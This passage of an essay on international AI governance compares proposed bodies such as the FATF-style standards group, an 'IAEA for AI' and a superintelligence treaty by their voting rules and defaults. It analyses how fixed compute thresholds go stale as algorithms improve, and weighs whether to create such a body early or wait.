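4. The most serious cases go on the "black list", and members must apply extra checks to business with them. At the end of 2025 that list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

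The FATF cannot fine banks or governments. The FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* explains that large banks adjust their policies to the FATF's findings and so enforce them unofficially. A bank that handles a risky customer badly can face very large fines and lose its access to dollar payments, so many banks stop dealing with blacklisted countries.

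The FATF's consensus rule is slightly looser than strict consensus. In February 2018 the United States and its allies wanted to put Pakistan on the grey list, and China, Turkey and the Gulf Cooperation Council objected. China and the Gulf states then gave way. Reuters reported at the time that Turkey still objected, but that under the FATF's rules one country could not block the listing alone. A larger group still can. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, but by the end of 2025 it had not put Russia on its grey list or its black list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

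The FATF has also been evaluating the United States, one of its founders. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* presents the evaluation as one of the few remaining outside checks on Washington as the United States leaves many international organisations. In *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, however, Bullough questions whether the FATF will treat a superpower as it treats small countries. He writes that the Trump administration has broken an American promise to make shell companies more transparent.

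#### Who would have the veto

According to a Bulgarian summary of his article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, Trager wants the United States and China to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, though they would have to follow the same rules as everyone else. His reason for including them is that they have more than four fifths of the world's computing power for AI. He thinks the body would be worth founding even if they stayed out at first, because their companies would still want to sell in Europe, India, Japan and other member markets.

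If consensus means that nobody objects, either country could block a new standard and perhaps its own listing. If the core group copied the FATF's practice in the Pakistan case, a lone objector could not block a decision. The published accounts of the proposal do not specify which rule he intends, who else would be in the core group, or whether a country could take part in the decision on its own certificate.

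It is also unclear what would happen by default if the members could not agree whether a country complies, and this would matter as much as the voting rule. Trager describes both trading only with countries that meet the standards and refusing exports to listed countries. If trade requires a certificate, the country loses its access until the members agree. If trade stops only after a listing, the country keeps its access, and one friendly government in the core group could protect it for years.

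### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal came from Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who suggested in spring 2023 that the world might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and restrict their use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The OpenAI proposal had no rule for who would sit on the agency's board or how it would decide. If the agency closely copied the IAEA, a majority of its board could find a country in breach, but sanctions would be left to the Security Council.

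Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment, people had largely stopped looking for a single institution because the problems and participants were too varied. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil similarly argues that a global agency would be too broad to handle the different problems AI causes in different fields, and he would rather update existing UN bodies. This objection is strong against an agency for AI in general, which would have to deal with anything from job losses to weapons, but weaker against one that only monitors the training of the most capable models.

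Critics also doubt the nuclear record itself. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which argues against an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), points out that four more countries have built nuclear weapons since the treaty began. It gives most of the credit for restraint to American promises to defend allies, which reduced their need for a bomb. In the treaty's defense, the annotations to the draft treaty against superintelligence note that India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and that North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. They add that people generally credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down. The American promises and the NPT probably both helped, but neither side can show how many countries would have built a bomb without the NPT. The drafters acknowledge that a few exceptions would be worse under their treaty,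 because they think one superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

Another objection concerns what inspectors can count. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* notes that governments kept nuclear technology under tight control from the start, while AI is already part of everyday life. It recommends learning from the UN's civil aviation agency instead. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that a finished AI model is a file that nobody can recall once copies have spread. Supporters of inspection answer that AI chips are physical objects and that training a frontier model takes a great many of them. The draft treaty therefore has the agency track each AI chip from the factory to a declared building. Tracking chips would help most with models that nobody has trained yet.

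In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean science university KAIST, uses the nuclear agency to make a more political point. He writes that the Americans and Soviets raced to build nuclear weapons but found room to cooperate once they saw that the weapons could destroy them both. He sees a similar opening with China, whose government has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control. He addresses whether rivals would join an agency at all and does not favour any particular voting rule.

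Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes moving the decision from governments to a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both states and AI companies. It would remove national vetoes from the discussion, but governments would still have to carry out what the assembly decided.

### Proposals that leave the voting rule open

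Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2025. It would require developers above a certain level of computing power to let auditors check their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, which would give the institutes much more authority than today's testing network has. The proposal's summary does not specify how many institutes would have to agree that a risk was unacceptable. Requiring consensus would let the least cautious institute block a pause, while allowing any one institute to order a pause would leave the decision to the most cautious.

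Regroup Playbook lists proposals that governments made at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Singapore proposed a framework convention, Türkiye a UN convention and Britain a set of global principles. Germany and Singapore wanted compulsory testing and incident reporting. A framework convention usually sets general duties and creates a conference of the parties, which works out the details in later protocols. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. The first text can be easy to sign, but the important votes come afterwards, so the conference's voting rule matters more than it would in a complete treaty. Singapore's proposal, as Regroup Playbook lists it, has no voting rule.

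Finland and Norway led a joint declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, that AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Accounts differ on whether it asked for a new agency. Regroup Playbook reports that the declaration urges governments to build on existing UN mechanisms while exploring whether they need a new institution. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that more than 30 leaders endorsed creating an international AI agency, apparently referring to the same declaration. Regroup Playbook's account is more specific and quotes the text, so it is probably more reliable. If it is right, the governments have not yet agreed that there should be an agency.

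LaForge and Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to act together, requiring developers to pass safety tests and independent audits before selling in their combined markets. This is close to Trager's plan, except that the United States and China would not have seats at the start.

Guterres had proposed a framework for assessing AI risks by September 2026, and in November he called for a framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The General Assembly planned an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, partly to build support for the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update. Neither the informal meeting nor the Dialogue can adopt binding rules.

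### The proposals compared

"Open" in the table means that the proposal, as its authors or the press have described it, leaves the point to negotiators.

| Proposal | Who sits | What share decides | Who can block alone | How technical limits change | If nothing is decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence treaty (ISIA) | All parties; a council of 15 with five permanent seats | Council majority for most decisions; conference's share open | Nobody in the council; any party on amendments | Director-general acts for 30 days, then a council majority | Emergency limits lapse; reported training runs may start after 30 days unless the agency extends its review |
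| Intelsat for AGI | Countries with over 1% of the investment | Majority by equity; for major decisions, two thirds of votes and of founders | United States | Probably by simple majority, so by the United States alone | No outside training above 10²⁷ operations; fate of the interim terms open |
| Trager's standards body | Core group with permanent US and Chinese seats | Consensus | Any core member, unless it follows FATF practice | Members revise the standards | Old standards stay; effect on trade unclear |
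| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Network of safety institutes | Open | Open | Open | Development apparently continues unless the institutes pause it |
| OpenAI founders' "IAEA" | Open | Open | Open | Open | National laws continue |
| Singapore's framework convention | Open | Open | Open | Probably by later protocols | National laws continue |
| Finnish-Norwegian declaration | Open | Open | Open | Open | Existing UN bodies continue |
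| Guterres's framework | Open | Open | Open | Open | Existing UN bodies continue |

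## Would a frontier AI body entrench safeguards or delay them?

Most of these proposals leave open whether a developer could train a model while the council was still debating it, though this can matter more than the voting rule.

If every member of an AI council had a veto, the veto would entrench safeguards or stall them depending on whether the council votes to allow training or to stop it. Suppose a treaty sets a limit on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, and has a council decide about anything larger. Under an approval rule, nobody may exceed the limit until the council agrees, so a single government can block the training. Under a prohibition rule, anyone may exceed it unless the council votes to stop them, so a single government can block the restraint.

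### Approval or prohibition

The default matters less as the veto gets weaker. The table shows how many votes a developer would need on a council of 15 if every member votes.

| Votes the council needs for a decision | Votes a developer needs under an approval rule | Votes a developer needs under a prohibition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 |

With a simple majority, the approval and prohibition rules give the same result unless members abstain or stay away. If every member has a veto, the developer needs every government's support under the approval rule but only its own government's under the prohibition rule.

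Researchers have proposed both stricter and lighter rules for national regulators to enforce. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that companies should notify their government of very large training runs and later submit evidence that a run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would have companies notify a regulator in confidence and assess the risks, without a licensing system. An approval rule is much harder on developers when a council of rival governments has to give the approval, because a national regulator can decide alone.

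The states ahead in AI would have the most reason to resist it. The United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). If both had a veto under an approval rule, American companies would need China's permission for every model above the limit. A country with no frontier developer would give up very little. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reported.

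A leading state might still see an advantage in an approval rule, because it would keep the models it had already trained while its rivals would need its vote to catch up. Those rivals might object, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

Negotiators could soften the rule by setting two limits. Training runs between the two could go ahead after a waiting period unless the council stopped them, and only the few runs above the higher limit would need approval. The draft treaty against superintelligence has a similar waiting period for smaller runs but bans larger ones.

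### A two-year deadlock

An approval rule protects only against training above its compute limit, and any fixed limit goes out of date. Suppose the members set the limit at 10²⁶ operations because they think a model trained with that much compute would be dangerous, and then fail to agree on any change for two years.

Meanwhile, researchers find better training methods, so a model of the same capability needs less compute. If the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, the dangerous model needs a ninth of the original compute after two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it falls to a sixth each year, the model needs one thirty-sixth, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. That is less than 3 per cent of the permitted compute, so a developer could build the model without needing permission. If the compute needed falls by a factor *g* each year, a limit *L* has to fall to *L*/*g*ᵗ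 after *t* years to give the same protection.

The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Over the two years, the cost of the dangerous model would fall to about one fifteenth of its starting level at the slower rate and one sixtieth at the faster one.

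#### How fast do algorithms improve?

The faster figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single capability score, *C*. The study assumes that *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute raises the score and *b* is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated an average *k* of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differed in size but not in training method. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, or about six. But using each family's *k* separately gave factors of about four, five and twenty.

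Other researchers have measured somewhat different things:

- Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 how quickly the compute needed for a given performance had halved, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) works from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It therefore measures the cost of using a model rather than training one.
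- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, counts only the gains that remain when the data and the size of the model stay the same.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, whoever built it.
- In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews the published estimates and gives his own best guess, which he says might change from day to day.

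The table converts each estimate into its effect over the two-year deadlock. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated them in different ways.

| Estimate | Factor by which compute needed falls in a year | Factor over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 7 (3–40) |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | About 9 |
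| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (1–50) | 36 (1–2,500) |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 100 (4–2,500) |
| MIRI | 60 | 3,600 |

Ho found published estimates of the rate ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and the tests used to compare models go out of date within a year or two. Some studies, including one of his own, also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods, which he calls clearly false. A council that had to agree on the rate before changing the limit would find respectable evidence for almost any position.

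The limit might itself slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, those gains would slow. But the study extrapolates from experiments with at most 10¹⁸ operations to models trained with about 10²³, and Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute. It would be risky for a council to rely on this effect.

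Members might also disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Belfield describes such thresholds as a way to single out the few largest training runs, so he expects them to rise over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute for these runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger after two years, and a frozen threshold would catch many developers it was never meant to cover. A government worried about a fixed level of danger would instead want to lower the threshold. During a deadlock, both sides could reasonably say the threshold was wrong.

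### Three ways to keep the limit current

The members could let a technical committee change the limit. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for pausing large training runs worldwide, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel meet regularly. They point out that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

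A committee would be faster than a council, but governments would still have to appoint its members. A government that could not veto a new limit might block appointments to the committee, as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges. The committee might also deadlock if it worked by consensus and its members took instructions from their governments.

The treaty could avoid the need for a decision by automatically cutting the limit to a third of its previous level every year unless the council voted otherwise. But estimates vary so widely that any such formula would be risky. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, the limit would be about 11 times too high after two years. At Gundlach's rate, it would be about three and a half times too low and would stop training that the members had meant to allow.

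Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest instead adjusting the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. This would follow actual progress more closely, but a developer that found a more efficient method would have a reason to hide it. They also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

The members could also have the limit expire unless they renewed it. This might make the limit easier to agree on, but if no limit applies after the expiry date, its opponents only have to wait, as Russia did with the North Korea panel. The treaty could instead bring in a much stricter limit on that date, which would give states with large AI companies a reason to keep negotiating, but also a reason not to sign.

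Automatic reduction is probably the best protection against deadlock, provided that a committee can correct the rate and a large majority of the council can overrule it. Expiry suits emergency powers better than it suits the main safeguard.

None of these remedies makes a lower limit easy to enforce. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough. He therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on AI research, perhaps with regular interviews of researchers. Governments would find such restrictions much harder to accept than a limit on data centres.

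### The case for starting early

Supporters of early action think governments should create a body before they agree on what it should forbid. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that governments' ability to govern AI must evolve "just as quickly as the technology itself", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other.

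Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late. He thinks governments have no reliable way to know when they are about to lose the ability to restrain AI. Some of the changes he fears, such as the release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse. His argument should also appeal to governments that do not share MIRI's aim of a ban but want to keep the option open.

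An early body would have the benefit of regular contact between governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the US-China dialogue partly as a way to prevent misunderstandings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. One objection is that governments cancel such meetings when relations are worst, as China did in 2022 with its military maritime talks with the US.

The body could also collect information that members would need later. Barnett suggests that governments tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Sceptics can point to Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025)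 summarises this work. Satellites can already find many data centres, so members would probably share those locations long before they shared what their unreleased models can do.

The strongest reason to set up a body early is that governments could act through it after a serious incident. Hatz writes that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, historians of the early atomic age, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. A shock caused by AI might create another short period like this, and without an existing body, governments could spend much of it arguing about seats and voting rules.

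But the UN had an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and it failed anyway. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a more encouraging example, because its members already had a staff and a majority voting rule and so could take over the Syria investigation. An early AI body would help in the same way only if its members had already agreed on how to give it new tasks over one government's objection.

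### The case for waiting

Critics fear that talk would replace action, as Dimitrov found it did with forests. On 9 November 2026 France announced a joint text on AI security, supported by governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers promised to report known risks and provide ways to shut down their models. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *Seguridad internacional de la AI* (2026).

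Such promises do harm only if governments would otherwise have done more. The Trump administration openly opposes international rules, so it does not need an ineffective body as an excuse. The danger is greater with governments that favour regulation but might put off their own laws while talks continue, as some have put off a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. A treaty could reduce this risk by stating that members may adopt stricter rules at any time, alone or in smaller groups.

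Early standards might also regulate the wrong thing. Gomes points out that very little further training can remove a model's safeguards, and cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough. No plausible compute limit would catch training runs that small. Barnett concedes that researchers do not yet know how to turn test results into a reliable measure of danger, although he draws the opposite conclusion about when to act.

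A hasty restriction can have unintended effects. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models after someone reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The government could change its order on its own, but a mistake in a treaty might last for years.

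Belfield answers this objection by proposing to build an international AI agency in stages, starting with joint tests of models and the existing network of institutes. Monitoring of safeguards would come later, followed by trial inspections of data centres. Members could then learn what they can measure before they set limits. But any government could halt the plan at the voluntary stage, which would suit those that never wanted inspections.

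The objection most likely to keep countries out is that early rules would lock in the advantages of whoever is ahead. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to maintain American nuclear dominance. They think AI proposals that preserve one nation's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Smaller countries have a similar complaint. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A licensing system could also protect leading companies, which can afford to comply more easily than newcomers.

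Supporters reply that the leaders will keep their advantage even without a treaty, and that a body could offer other countries something in return. Belfield proposes giving members access to advanced chips if they accept the body's safeguards. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of computing power. These offers might persuade countries that have little computing power, but they would appeal less to China, which has its own developers and wants to catch up with the United States.

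### Where AI differs from weapons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear technology recur throughout them, including the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement about its risks. She argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because a failure like the Baruch Plan can be instructive even if the technologies differ. Her argument is fair, though she deliberately selected authors who had found something to learn from nuclear history. Predicting whether a standing body would work also requires a closer match than drawing a warning does.

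Governments owned the missiles that the Standing Consultative Commission discussed, but private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government can promise only what it can make those companies do. This difference weakens the comparison with the US-Soviet commissions more than the comparison with the Montreal Protocol, since private companies also made CFCs. But those companies had substitutes to sell. An AI company that had to stop training larger models could keep selling its existing ones, but its investors would have put in money expecting more than that. Belfield thinks governments would need to regulate only five to ten of the biggest companies, which makes the task more manageable.

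Secrecy about how companies train their models is a bigger problem for the comparison. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability differs between developers by a factor of up to 61. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, one company could therefore train a far more capable model than another. Arms inspectors could count missile launchers without knowing how the missiles worked, but an AI inspector who knew only the number of operations would have a poor idea of what the model could do. Companies also have commercial reasons not to explain their training methods.

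The small number of leading states strengthens the comparison, at least for now. As with strategic weapons in 1972, an agreement between two governments would cover most of the problem. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each sensitive item on the main international list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. But Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. The United States and China do not yet agree that frontier AI threatens them both.

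Researchers disagree about verification. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology was so hard to control. Mauricio Baker, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled by focusing on chips and preparing verification methods in advance. Others note that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation to help inspectors find them. Barnett is somewhat hopeful because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

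Vetoes, blocked appointments and expiring mandates worked in much the same way in bodies for trade, whaling and chemical weapons, so they would probably work that way in a body for AI despite these differences. The record of patient talks is a less reliable guide. The six-year Krasnoyarsk dispute could end well because the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar in view of American satellites. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train, but Barnett writes that it can then run on a few, and that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage. If a government agreed to delete such a model after a six-year dispute, the other members would have no reliable way to confirm that every copy was gone.
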